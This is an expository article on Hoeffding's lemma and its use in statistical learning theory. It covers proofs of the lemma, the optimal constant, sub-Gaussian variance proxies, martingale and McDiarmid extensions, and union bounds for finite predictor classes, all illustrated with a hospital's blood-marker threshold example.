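# Hoeffding's lemma, generalisation bounds for bounded losses, and why the square-root rate in sample size is tight

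## Bounded losses, sample averages and the question of the rate

In statistical learning theory, a generalisation bound is an inequality that limits how far a prediction rule's average error on the data at hand can lie from its expected error on new data. Most such bounds assume that the error on a single prediction cannot exceed a known amount, and most of them start from Hoeffding's lemma, a result in probability that turns this assumption into a statement about averages. The resulting bounds shrink like 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so a hundred times more data makes them only ten times tighter. Better proofs or learning methods cannot improve this rate in general, because on some problems no method does better than 1/√n. Much faster rates hold on other problems with more structure.

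### The setting

Suppose a hospital wants to predict from one blood marker whether a patient has a certain disease. It has n = 10,000 past records, each with a marker level and a diagnosis. A *predictor* h maps inputs to outputs. Here, it outputs "yes" if the marker level exceeds some threshold and "no" otherwise. A *class* H is a set of predictors, say, one for each of 1,000 candidate thresholds.

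A *loss* measures the error of each prediction. For yes/no problems the usual choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. It is a *bounded loss*, meaning that it always lies in a known interval, in this case [0,1]. Squared error is also bounded if the predictions and the true values are, as Alquier notes in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021). Any bounded loss can be rescaled to [0,1], but a small difference on that scale can be large in the original units. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm for which a missed fire costs 3,000,000 Danish kroner and a false alarm costs 2,000. Dividing by 3,000,000 puts the loss in [0,1], but a margin of error of 0.01 on that scale is 30,000 kroner, the cost of fifteen false alarms.

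The *risk* L(h) is the expected loss of h on a new patient. It can't be observed because it depends on the unknown distribution of patients. The *empirical risk* L̂(h) is the average loss on the 10,000 records, which we can compute. For example, a threshold that gets 800 records wrong has L̂(h) = 0.08. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) means choosing a predictor in the class with the smallest empirical risk. The smallest true risk in the class is the *best-in-class risk*, L*. It may be large if the marker has little to do with the disease, and a learner that can only choose among thresholds can't achieve a lower risk than L*, however much data it has.

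All of this assumes that the records are drawn independently from one distribution and that future patients come from the same distribution. Seldin's warning example is a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter. Bounds of the kind discussed here give no guarantee in that case.

### The gap and the excess risk

"The rate" can refer to either of two quantities. The *generalisation gap* of h, L(h) − L̂(h), is how much worse the predictor does on new patients than on the records. The *excess risk* of a learned predictor ĥ, L(ĥ) − L*, is how much worse it does on new patients than the best threshold in the class. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi treat bounds on the two as separate types of result in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*. A bound on the gap yields what Alquier calls a numerical certificate, for instance that the risk is at most 0.12 with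 probability 0.99. It does not show whether 0.12 is the best that the class allows or whether a larger sample would lower it, which is a question about the excess risk.

Either the gap or the excess risk can be small when the other is not. A learner that ignores the records and answers "no" for everyone has a very small gap, but its excess risk does not shrink as records are added. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) uses constant learners of this sort as its easy case. Another rule might return the stored diagnosis for any marker level in the records and apply the best threshold to every other level. If no two patients ever share an exact level, this rule has zero empirical risk and a gap equal to L*. It does exactly as well as the best threshold on new patients, so its excess risk is zero.

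For ERM, though, one short argument ties the excess risk to the gaps. Let Δ be the largest absolute gap |L(h) − L̂(h)| over all h in the class, and let g be a predictor in the class with L(g) = L*. Then

> L(ĥ) − L(g) = [L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ)] + [L̂(ĥ) − L̂(g)] + [L̂(g) − L(g)]
>
> ≤ Δ + 0 + Δ
>
> = 2Δ.

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because ERM chose ĥ for having the smallest empirical risk. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Lecture 3*, gives the argument in this form. There is no probability in it. If every one of the 1,000 thresholds has a gap of at most 0.02 in absolute value, the threshold that ERM picks is within 0.04 of the best, and that is simple arithmetic. (On average over samples the factor of two goes away. L̂(ĥ) never exceeds L̂(g), and L̂(g) averages to L*, so the expected excess risk of ERM is at most its own expected gap.)

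Replacing the gap of one predictor by the worst gap in the whole class gives a rate that, for some adversarial distribution, can be improved only in its constant. *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Active Learning* (2022) states this for any class, crediting Vladimir Vapnik's work of 1995, though it acknowledges that the step can seem highly suboptimal. The claim must exclude trivial classes, since the excess risk is zero when there is only one predictor to choose from.

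The inequality also turns a lower bound on ERM's excess risk into a lower bound on Δ. If the excess risk is 0.01 on some sample, then Δ is at least 0.005 on that sample. However, a large Δ does not imply a large excess risk. Suppose the diagnoses were fair coin flips, unrelated to the marker. Every threshold would have risk 1/2, so every learner would have zero excess risk, but the empirical risk of each threshold would still vary around 1/2 by about half a percentage point. Gaps of order 1/√n between empirical and true risk are therefore easy to produce. Proving that the excess risk must sometimes be that large is harder, because fluctuations that raise or lower all the empirical risks by the same amount do not change ERM's choice.

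### What "with probability 1−δ" covers

For a single predictor, fixed before anyone looks at the records, Hoeffding's inequality (which follows from the lemma) gives with probability at least 1−δ

> |L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is 0.0136. If the hospital takes its threshold from a textbook and finds errors on 8% of the records, it can put the risk between about 6.6% and 9.4%.

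The 95% refers to the draw of the sample. The risk L(h) is fixed but unknown, and Seldin points out that the correct reading is that L̂(h) is seldom far from L(h), although the bound is usually written as if L(h) were random. If a thousand hospitals each drew their own 10,000 records from the same distribution, then on average at most fifty would hold a sample for which the inequality fails. None of the fifty could tell this from its own records. Raising the confidence level widens the margin only slowly, because the margin depends on δ through a logarithm. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 widens it from 0.0136 to 0.0223.

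The inequality does not cover a predictor that the hospital chose by looking at the records. Bousquet and colleagues explain that each fixed predictor has a set of good samples, on which its gap is small, and that this set has probability at least 1−δ. But the set differs from predictor to predictor, so the hospital's sample may be good for most thresholds and bad for a few. ERM may pick one of those few because it performs better on the sample than it does in general.

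How badly this can go depends on the class. Seldin gives the example of predicting from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The sample contains n of the 2n students, and the class consists of every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers. Some assignment fits the sample perfectly, so ERM reaches zero empirical risk. But at least half of the students never appeared in the sample, and the chosen assignment is right for at most half of those, so the risk is at least 1/4. With n = 10,000, the gap is therefore at least 0.25, while the formula for a fixed predictor gives 0.0136. The usual remedy is a bound on Δ, which holds for all predictors in the class at once but becomes looser as the class gets richer.

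### What the square root costs in data

The square root arises because independent errors cancel in an average. The 0-1 loss on one record has a variance of at most 1/4. The average over n independent records has a variance of at most 1/(4n), so its standard deviation is at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.005 for 10,000 records.

Solving Hoeffding's inequality for the sample size gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) for a margin of ε, so halving the margin takes four times as many records. With 10,000 records the hospital gets a margin of 0.0136. It would need 40,000 to reach 0.0068 and a million to reach a tenth of the original margin. Under a 1/n rate, the same two improvements would take 20,000 and 100,000 records. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) use the common names *slow rate* for 1/√n and *fast rate* for 1/n, though "fast"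 often means any rate faster than 1/√n.

The rate a proof can reach depends heavily on what it assumes about L*. A problem is *realisable* if some predictor in the class has zero risk. In the hospital's case, one of the 1,000 thresholds would separate the sick from the healthy without error. The theory of "probably approximately correct" learning began with realisable problems. Alquier recalls that Leslie Valiant, who introduced the term, was considering exactly this case. The *agnostic* setting drops the assumption. Two patients with the same marker level may then have different diagnoses, or the true pattern may be one that no threshold can express. L* may still be zero, so an agnostic guarantee also applies to realisable problems. Impossibility results carry over in the opposite direction, because a hard realisable problem is also a hard case for agnostic learning.

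Krishnamurthy states sample sizes for both settings when the class is finite. For M predictors, ln(M/δ)/ε examples suffice in the realisable setting and 2 ln(2M/δ)/ε² in the agnostic one. For the hospital's 1,000 thresholds and δ = 0.05 the formulas give these numbers:

| Target excess risk ε | Examples that suffice, realisable | Examples that suffice, agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 2,120 |
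| 0.05 | 199 | 8,478 |
| 0.01 | 991 | 211,933 |
| 0.005 | 1,981 | 847,731 |

By these bounds, 10,000 records are more than enough to guarantee an excess risk of 0.005 if a perfect threshold exists, but slightly too few to guarantee 0.04 if the hospital cannot assume that. Both columns list sample sizes that are sufficient but may not be necessary, so the agnostic numbers may be so much larger only because the proof is loose. Ruling that out requires a lower bound, which shows that with fewer examples every learner fails on some distribution.

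### What "tight" can mean

Lower bounds of this kind concern the *minimax* excess risk, which is the best guarantee that any learner can have against the distribution that is worst for that learner:

> min over learners, max over distributions, of the expected value of L(ĥ) − L*.

In the minimax excess risk, the learner is fixed before the distribution is chosen, so a proof of a lower bound can use a different bad distribution for each learner. Krishnamurthy's version of the "no free lunch" theorem does this. For every learner, and every sample size up to half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some rule has zero risk but the learner, with probability at least 1/7, has risk at least 1/8. To prove an upper bound on the minimax excess risk, it is enough to find one learner that does well on all distributions, and this is usually ERM.

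People call an upper bound tight when a lower bound matches it, but "tight" can mean different things. The weakest claim is that the power of n is right, so no bound that shrinks like 1/n, or even like 1/n^0.6, can hold for all distributions. A bound with the right power of n can still depend wrongly on the complexity of the class, for example by growing with M where ln M would do. That would be a serious flaw, since going from a thousand predictors to a million multiplies M by a thousand but only doubles ln M.

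Theorists tend to ignore constant factors, perhaps too readily when the rate is a square root. If a bound is twice as large as it needs to be, it takes four times as many examples to guarantee the same accuracy, so the factor of two in the ERM argument could raise the requirement from 10,000 records to 40,000.

In a minimax lower bound, the hard distribution can change with n, so the bound doesn't show that the excess risk on one fixed distribution, such as that of the hospital's actual patients, keeps falling at only 1/√n as the number of records grows. Gastpar and colleagues instead call a bound tight if the two sides of the inequality are close with high probability, and *uniformly tight* if this holds for every pair of a distribution and a learning algorithm. A bound of order 1/√n may therefore be unimprovable in the minimax sense but loose by their standard for nearly every problem people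 care about. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues have a related complaint about guarantees that cover a whole class at once, which is that a rich class may still contain predictors that generalise well.

The evidence on the rate is of several kinds, which do not all concern the same sense of "rate". Proofs of upper bounds establish what a learner can achieve on every distribution. The claim that the rate is tight rests on constructed hard cases, some with exact calculations, which establish what no learner can beat. Other proofs obtain faster rates by adding assumptions, for instance that L* or the variance of the losses is small. Researchers have also computed bounds for actual trained models, where the constants and complexity terms matter at least as much as the power of n.

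## Hoeffding's lemma: proof, consequences and best constant

The hospital's margin of 0.0136 for a threshold from a textbook follows from a short inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Let X be a random variable that always lies in an interval [a,b], and write EX for its expected value. Then for every real number λ,

> E exp(λ(X − EX)) ≤ exp(λ²(b−a)²/8).

This is Hoeffding's lemma. Its left side, as a function of λ, is the *exponential moment* of the centred variable X − EX. Exponential moments suit averages because the exponential function turns sums into products. The exponential moment of a sum of independent variables is therefore the product of their exponential moments, so multiplying the bounds for 10,000 individual records gives a bound for their sum.

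The right side is the exponential moment of a normal variable with mean zero and variance (b−a)²/4. A centred variable is *sub-Gaussian* with *variance proxy* σ² if its exponential moment is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real λ. So every variable on [a,b] is sub-Gaussian after centring, with variance proxy (b−a)²/4. For a loss in [0,1], the proxy is 1/4 for any predictor and any distribution of patients.

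### Proof by convexity

The proof in Raginsky and Sason (2014), *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding*, starts from the shape of the exponential function. Its graph curves upward, so between a and b it lies below the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. For any x in [a,b] this means

> exp(λx) ≤ [(b−x)/(b−a)] exp(λa) + [(x−a)/(b−a)] exp(λb).

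The right side is linear in x, so its expectation depends on X only through the mean. Let p = (EX − a)/(b−a), which is the position of the mean within the interval (0 at the left end, 1 at the right). Taking expectations gives

> E exp(λX) ≤ (1−p) exp(λa) + p exp(λb).

The right side is the exponential moment of a random variable that has the same mean as X and takes the value b with probability p and the value a otherwise. It is therefore enough to prove the lemma for two-valued random variables.

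For a coin, only one function needs checking. Put s = λ(b−a), subtract the mean and take logarithms. The logarithm of the coin's centred exponential moment is

> H(s) = −ps + ln(1 − p + p exp(s)).

Both H(0) and H′(0) are zero. The second derivative is H″(s) = q(1−q), where q = p exp(s)/(1 − p + p exp(s)) lies between 0 and 1, so H″(s) is at most 1/4. By Taylor's theorem, H(s) equals s²/2 times the value of H″ at some point between 0 and s. Hence H(s) ≤ s²/8 = λ²(b−a)²/8, which completes the proof.

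Sutherland (2025), in *Concentration Inequalities*, proves without a chord that the coin's exponential moment is at least as large as X's. With X rescaled to [0,1], the derivative of E[exp(λX)] in λ is E[X exp(λX)]. For λ ≥ 0 this is at most E[X exp(λ)] = EX · exp(λ), which is the derivative for the coin, and for λ ≤ 0 the inequality reverses. Both moments equal 1 at λ = 0, so the coin's is at least as large for every λ.

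Among all losses in [0,1] with a given mean, the 0-1 loss has the largest exponential moment, so any upper bound on that moment also holds for losses with intermediate values, such as a rescaled squared error. Hoeffding wrote the chord argument only for the exponential, but Khribch and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026) point out in *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* that it works for every convex function. For a given mean, the 0-1 loss therefore also has the largest variance, expected absolute deviation, and expected excess over any given level.

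### Proof by reweighting

Rigollet and Hütter (2023), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, prove the lemma by changing the distribution of X instead of using a coin. We can assume that EX = 0, since subtracting the mean only shifts the interval. Let ψ(λ) = ln E exp(λX). We multiply the probability of each value x by exp(λx), then divide by E exp(λX) so that the probabilities still add up to one. This moves weight towards larger values when λ is positive and towards smaller values when it is negative.

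Differentiating ψ once gives E[X exp(λX)]/E exp(λX), which is the mean of X under the reweighted law. Differentiating again gives

> ψ″(λ) = E[X² exp(λX)]/E exp(λX) − (E[X exp(λX)]/E exp(λX))²,

which is the variance of X under that law. Reweighting changes the probabilities but leaves X in the same interval. No point of an interval of length b−a is further than (b−a)/2 from its midpoint, so the variance is at most (b−a)²/4 under any law whatever. Since ψ(0) and ψ′(0) are both zero, integrating this ceiling twice gives ψ(λ) ≤ λ²(b−a)²/8.

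Hoeffding's lemma can be loose because its proof by reweighting bounds the variance of the reweighted loss by 0.25 for every λ, and the variance can be much smaller. For a threshold that is wrong for 8% of patients, the variance is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736 at λ = 0. At λ = 1, the reweighted error probability is 19% and the variance is 0.155. The variance peaks at 0.25 when λ = ln 11.5 ≈ 2.44, where the reweighted error probability is one half, and then falls again. The variance bound is tight for a fair coin near λ = 0, but much looser for a coin that seldom comes up heads.

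Some textbooks prove a version of the lemma by symmetrisation, which compares X with an independent copy of itself. Sutherland objects that this gives a worse constant. The simplest version has 1/2 in place of 1/8, which doubles every margin and quadruples the sample size needed for a given accuracy.

### Hoeffding's inequality

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative random variable Y exceeds any c > 0 with probability at most EY/c. Applying this to an exponential turns bounds on exponential moments into bounds on probabilities. This is usually called Chernoff's technique, after a 1952 paper, though Raginsky and Sason trace it to Sergei Bernstein's 1927 probability textbook.

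Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the losses of a fixed predictor h on n independent records. Each has mean L(h), and their average is L̂(h). For any λ > 0,

> P(L̂(h) − L(h) ≥ t) = P(exp(λ Σ(Xᵢ − L(h))) ≥ exp(λnt))
>
> ≤ exp(−λnt) · E exp(λ(X₁ − L(h))) · … · E exp(λ(Xₙ − L(h)))
>
> ≤ exp(−λnt + nλ²/8).

The second line combines Markov's inequality with independence, and the third applies the lemma n times. The probability on the left does not involve λ, so we may choose the λ that makes the right side smallest. Gerbessiotis (2025), in *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds*, carries out the minimisation: the derivative of the exponent is zero at λ = 4t, where the exponent equals −4nt² + 2nt². The result is Hoeffding's inequality,

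> P(L̂(h) − L(h) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Replacing each Xᵢ by −Xᵢ gives the same bound for L(h) − L̂(h), the generalisation gap. Adding the two probabilities gives the two-sided bound, hence the 2 in ln(2/δ). If the i-th variable has its own interval [aᵢ,bᵢ], the same steps give the bound exp(−2n²t²/Σ(bᵢ−aᵢ)²), so the margin grows in proportion to the range of the loss.

Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to δ and solving for t gives a one-sided margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, this is 0.0122. If the threshold's true error rate is 1/2, the standard deviation of L̂(h) is 0.005, and the normal approximation gives a margin of 1.645 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0082. Guaranteeing that margin with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 22,000 records.

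Almost all of this difference comes from Markov's inequality, not the lemma. For a fair coin at the relevant λ, which is about 0.05, the product of the 10,000 exponential moments differs from the lemma's bound by only 0.03%. A deviation of 0.0122 is 2.45 standard deviations, which a normal variable exceeds with probability of about 0.7%, while the bound is 5%. Rigollet and Hütter bound the normal tail beyond z standard deviations by exp(−z²/2)/(z√(2π)). Hoeffding's inequality has the same exponential but lacks the factor in front, which is about one sixth here. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, recounts that nobody improved the 1963 bounds until Michel Talagrand added missing factors of this sort in 1995. The exponent cannot be improved. Raginsky and Sason check this for fair coins by using the central limit theorem to find the limiting probability, which has the same exponent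 as Hoeffding's bound.

The wider margin is guaranteed at every sample size, unlike the normal approximation's. Chebyshev's inequality also holds at every sample size and needs only the variance, but its margin widens quickly as δ falls. Sutherland tabulates the two-sided margins in standard deviations of the average. The sub-Gaussian column assumes a variance proxy equal to the variance, as for a fair coin.

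| δ | Normal approximation | Sub-Gaussian bound | Chebyshev's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.001 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 31.6 |
| 0.0001 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 100.0 |
| 0.00001 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 316.2 |

The choice between the two guaranteed bounds hardly matters at δ = 0.1, but it matters a great deal when the bound must hold for a thousand thresholds at once on the same sample, because each threshold then gets only a small share of the allowed failure probability.

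### Why 1/8 cannot be lowered

Let X equal a or b with probability 1/2 each. Its distance from the mean is always (b−a)/2, so its centred exponential moment is the hyperbolic cosine of λ(b−a)/2, and for small λ

> E exp(λ(X − EX)) = 1 + λ²(b−a)²/8 + terms of order λ⁴.

Suppose the lemma held with a constant c < 1/8 in place of 1/8. Its right side would be 1 + cλ²(b−a)² plus terms of order λ⁴, which is smaller than the left side for nonzero λ close enough to zero. This contradicts the inequality, so no constant below 1/8 works for all variables on an interval.

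The same expansion works for any distribution. For small λ the logarithm of the centred exponential moment is λ²/2 times the variance, plus terms of order λ³, so a variance proxy can never be smaller than the variance. Arbel, Marchal and Nguyen (2019), in *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables*, use this to characterise the best proxy. Let

> v(λ) = (2/λ²) ln E exp(λ(X − EX)).

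The best proxy is the largest value of v over all λ, and v(λ) tends to the variance as λ tends to zero. For a loss uniform on [0,1], the maximum is at λ = 0, so the best proxy is the variance, 1/12. With that proxy, the hospital's one-sided margin would be 0.0071 instead of 0.0122, but the hospital would have to know that the loss is uniform.

The best proxy exceeds the variance whenever the third central moment E(X − EX)³ is nonzero. Near λ = 0, v(λ) is approximately the variance plus λ/3 times this moment, so v rises above the variance on one side of zero. Arbel and colleagues also show that symmetry does not guarantee that the best proxy equals the variance. For example, the symmetric variable that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 has a best proxy larger than its variance. They also construct an asymmetric three-valued variable for which the two are equal.

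### The best proxy for a biased coin

The loss of a good classifier is a very skewed coin. Its third central moment is p(1−p)(1−2p), where p is the probability of an error, and this is zero only for a fair coin (or one that always lands the same way). The best variance proxy is

> σ² = (1−2p) / (2 ln((1−p)/p)),

with the value 1/4 at p = 1/2. Michael Kearns and Lawrence Saul published the corresponding exponential-moment inequality in 1998. By the comparison with coins, it holds for every loss in [0,1] with mean p, not only for the 0-1 loss. Marchal and Arbel (2017), in *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions*, find an early form of it in Hoeffding's own paper, which contains a tail bound with this constant for deviations above the mean when p is less than 1/2.

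One direction of the claim takes a line of algebra. At λ = 2 ln((1−p)/p), reweighting turns an error probability of p into 1−p, and the logarithm of the centred exponential moment is (1−2p) ln((1−p)/p). A valid proxy must make λ²σ²/2 at least this large, and solving for σ² gives the formula. It is harder to show that no other λ requires a larger σ². Daniel Berend and Aryeh Kontorovich proved the inequality rigorously but left open whether v has only one peak, which they called an "intriguing open problem". Schlemm (2014) solved it in *The Kearns-Saul Inequality for Bernoulli and Poisson-Binomial Distributions* by counting inflection points, and Arbel and colleagues later gave a different proof using a differential equation.

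The formula gives these values:

| Error probability p | Variance p(1−p) | Best variance proxy | Proxy divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.236 | 1.1 |
| 0.08 | 0.0736 | 0.172 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.107 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0.072 | 72 |

At p = 0.01 the best proxy is less than half of Hoeffding's 1/4, but it is still eleven times the variance. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the one-sided margin falls from 0.0122 to 0.0080, while the normal approximation gives 0.0016. A bound of the form exp(λ²σ²/2) that holds for every λ therefore cannot take full advantage of a small variance. Rigollet and Hütter attribute the absence of the variance to the generality of Hoeffding's inequality, and the table shows that knowing p recovers only part of the tightness lost by leaving the variance out.

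The obstacle is that the bound must hold for every λ. At p = 0.01, the proxy must be 0.107 to cover λ = 9.2, but the calculation for 10,000 records uses a λ of only 0.075. Bernstein's inequality restricts λ to a bounded range, which keeps the variance in the leading term. Minimising over λ exactly, without a quadratic bound, gives the relative-entropy form of Hoeffding's bound.

When p is below 1/2, the obstacle also arises only for positive λ, because v increases from the far left to its single peak at a positive λ and is therefore smaller than the variance for every negative λ. Negative λ are used to bound the probability that the records show fewer errors than they should. For that bound, the variance itself serves as a proxy, and the margin at p = 0.01 is 0.0024. Raginsky and Sason present a refinement by Berend and Kontorovich that exploits this asymmetry. It helps a hospital certify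 a single threshold, where the danger is that the records show too few errors. The ERM argument needs both directions, because the records may also make the best threshold in the class look worse than it is.

### Dependent losses

Hoeffding's inequality used independence only to split the exponential moment of a sum into a product. A weaker condition is enough. Suppose that the hospital refits its threshold after every patient. Let hₖ₋₁ be the threshold that it has fitted to the first k−1 patients, and let

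> ξₖ = (loss of hₖ₋₁ on patient k) − L(hₖ₋₁).

These differences are dependent, since an unusual early patient affects all later thresholds. But given the first k−1 patients, the threshold hₖ₋₁ is fixed and patient k is a new draw, so ξₖ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1. Sequences with conditional mean zero given the past are called *martingale differences*.

The lemma applies to the last difference, conditionally on everything before it:

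> E exp(λ(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)) = E[exp(λ(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ₋₁)) · E(exp(λξₙ) | first n−1 patients)]
>
> ≤ exp(λ²/8) · E exp(λ(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ₋₁)).

Repeating the step n times gives exp(nλ²/8), the same bound as for independent losses, and the rest of the derivation does not change. With 10,000 patients and probability at least 95%, the average risk of the thresholds that the hospital used exceeds their average observed loss by less than 0.0122. The hospital chose every threshold by looking at data, but this does not loosen the bound, because it tested each one on a patient who had played no part in the choice.

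The general statement is the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. If, given the past, ξₖ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length cₖ, then

> P(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ ≥ r) ≤ exp(−2r²/(c₁² + … + cₙ²)).

Hoeffding proved it for independent sums and discussed some dependent ones, and Kazuoki Azuma extended it to martingale differences in 1967. Many books assume |ξₖ| ≤ dₖ instead. The interval then has length 2dₖ, and the exponent becomes −r²/(2Σdₖ²). Raginsky and Sason also show that the same bound holds for the largest partial sum, not just the last. The hospital can therefore check the running total after every patient, and the chance that it ever crosses r is no greater than the bound for the final total.

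Dependence also arises when a hospital draws the records for an audit from a finite archive without replacement. Each draw changes what remains, but the draws are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Sharper Hoeffding Bound for Weighted Sums of Exchangeable Random Variables*, prove a version of Hoeffding's bound for weighted sums of such draws, measured from the archive's average. For an archive of N records, their variance proxy is about 1 + 3/(2N) times its value in the independent case, which is a factor of 1.00015 for 10,000 records. Rina Foygel Barber's 2024 bound had a factor of about 1.0009 for the same N. Lee and Kim also show that some excess of order 1/N is unavoidable if the weights are arbitrary.

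### Functions of the whole sample

The losses need not enter through a sum at all. Let f be any function of n independent records, and suppose that changing the i-th record, with the others fixed, changes f by at most dᵢ. McDiarmid's inequality, named after Colin McDiarmid, then gives

> P(f − Ef ≥ r) ≤ exp(−2r²/(d₁² + … + dₙ²)).

Raginsky and Sason's proof reveals the records one at a time. Before any record is known, the best forecast of f is Ef, and after the last one it is f. Let ξₖ be the change in the forecast when record k becomes known. The ξₖ are martingale differences, and they add up to f − Ef. Given the first k−1 records, the new forecast depends only on record k, so its possible values differ by at most dₖ. ξₖ therefore lies in an interval of length dₖ whose position depends only on those earlier records, and the lemma contributes a factor of exp(λ²dₖ²/8) at each step.

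A cruder argument uses only |ξₖ| ≤ dₖ, which allows ξₖ an interval twice as long and makes the exponent four times smaller. Raginsky and Sason illustrate the difference with an example. Suppose that each of 10,000 patients independently picks one of 10,000 appointment slots at random. About 10,000/e, or 3,679, slots stay empty, and if one patient changes slot, the number of empty slots changes by at most one. The chance that this number differs from 3,679 by more than 201 is at most 27% by the cruder argument and at most 0.07% by McDiarmid's inequality.

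For generalisation bounds, the most useful choice of f is Δ, the largest gap in the class. Changing one record changes the empirical risk of every predictor by at most 1/n, and so it changes Δ by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality with dᵢ = 1/n gives

> P(Δ − EΔ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

With 10,000 records, Δ exceeds its expectation by less than 0.0122 with probability at least 95%. This margin is the same as for a single predictor and does not depend on the size of the class. A rich class can still have a large Δ, but then EΔ is also large. Richness affects the bound only through EΔ, which the inequality does not help to compute.

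### Losses without a bound

If the loss has no known upper limit, no margin can depend only on n and δ. Suppose a predictor has a loss of 1,000,000 on one patient in a million and zero on everyone else. Its risk is 1, but with probability 99% a sample of 10,000 records includes no such patient, and the empirical risk is then zero. Multiplying the rare loss by a thousand multiplies this gap by a thousand and leaves those records unchanged. Every such distribution is bounded, so the lemma applies to each, but only with an interval that the hospital cannot learn from its records.

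Other conditions can replace a bound, and how many of the results still hold depends on how quickly large losses become rare. Normal noise is unbounded but sub-Gaussian, so every result that uses only the variance proxy still holds, including the exponential bound for averages. The comparison with a fixed worst case also has a counterpart, which Khribch and Chérief-Abdellatif report was proved by Zhang in 2026. If a variable has variance proxy σ², the expected value of any convex function of it is at most the expected value of the same function of a normal variable with standard deviation σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ. No constant smaller than √(π/2) works, because a fair coin with values ±σ has the same mean absolute value as that normal variable.

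Exponential tails are heavier than sub-Gaussian ones. Rigollet and Hütter give the example of a Laplace variable, which exceeds t in absolute value with probability exp(−t). Its exponential moment is 1/(1−λ²) when |λ| < 1 and infinite otherwise, so it has no variance proxy. But the moment is at most exp(2λ²) when |λ| < 1/2, and the derivation of Hoeffding's inequality still works if λ stays in that range. For t below 2, it bounds the probability that the average of n independent Laplace variables exceeds t by exp(−nt²/8). The 1/√n rate therefore still holds for small deviations, and only the probabilities of large ones fall more slowly than in the sub-Gaussian case.

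If we assume only that the variance is finite, we can still use Chebyshev's inequality. Its bound on the deviation still shrinks like 1/√n, but as the failure probability δ decreases, it grows like 1/√δ instead of √(ln(1/δ)). Sutherland shows that the inequality is exact for some variables. One such variable equals zero with probability 1−δ, and 1/√δ or −1/√δ with probability δ/2 each. It has mean zero and variance 1, and it lies 1/√δ from its mean with probability exactly δ.

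The logarithmic loss of a language model also has no upper limit, because the model can give the correct next word a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Researchers who want to apply the lemma first smooth the model's predictions so that the loss is bounded.

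## Upper bounds for finite and weighted sets of predictors

Suppose a hospital has ten records and 1,000 predictors, each of which answers "yes" or "no" for every patient by the toss of a fair coin. Every predictor has a risk of 1/2. If the hospital picks one predictor in advance, the chance that it gets all ten records right is 1/1,024, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds this chance by exp(−5), or 0.7%. But the chance that at least one of the 1,000 gets all ten right is 62%. ERM would then choose such a predictor, with an empirical risk of zero and a gap of 1/2.

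Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to this predictor, because the hospital chose it for making few errors on these same records. A guarantee for ERM therefore needs a bound on the largest gap over all predictors in the class.

### The union bound

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the *union bound*. For a class of M predictors, together with Hoeffding's inequality, it gives

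> P(some h in H has L(h) − L̂(h) ≥ t) ≤ M exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, every h in the class satisfies

> L(h) − L̂(h) ≤ √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The predictors need not be independent, and the hospital may choose among them in any way, including by testing them repeatedly on the records. For a million predictors, 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.029, compared with 0.0122 for a single predictor.

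The margin depends on the class size M only through ln M because each predictor's failure probability falls exponentially in nt². Multiplying M by a thousand multiplies the total failure probability by a thousand, and adding ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 to 2nt² cancels this. With Chebyshev's inequality, each failure probability falls only like 1/(nt²), so the margin grows like √M. The table compares the two inequalities for 10,000 records and δ = 0.05. Its last column gives the number of records needed to bring the margin back to 0.0122 using Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound.

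| Predictors M | Margin, Hoeffding | Margin, Chebyshev | Records for a margin of 0.0122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0122 | 0.022 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0223 | 0.71 | 33,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0290 | 22 | 56,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0344 | 707 | 79,000 |

Every thousandfold increase in the class costs the hospital the same 23,000 extra records.

For the excess risk of ERM, the earlier argument used the largest absolute gap twice. This is slightly wasteful. The second use concerns only the best threshold g, which does not depend on the records, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single predictor covers it. Splitting δ equally between the two parts gives

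> L(ĥ) − L* ≤ √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n)) + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

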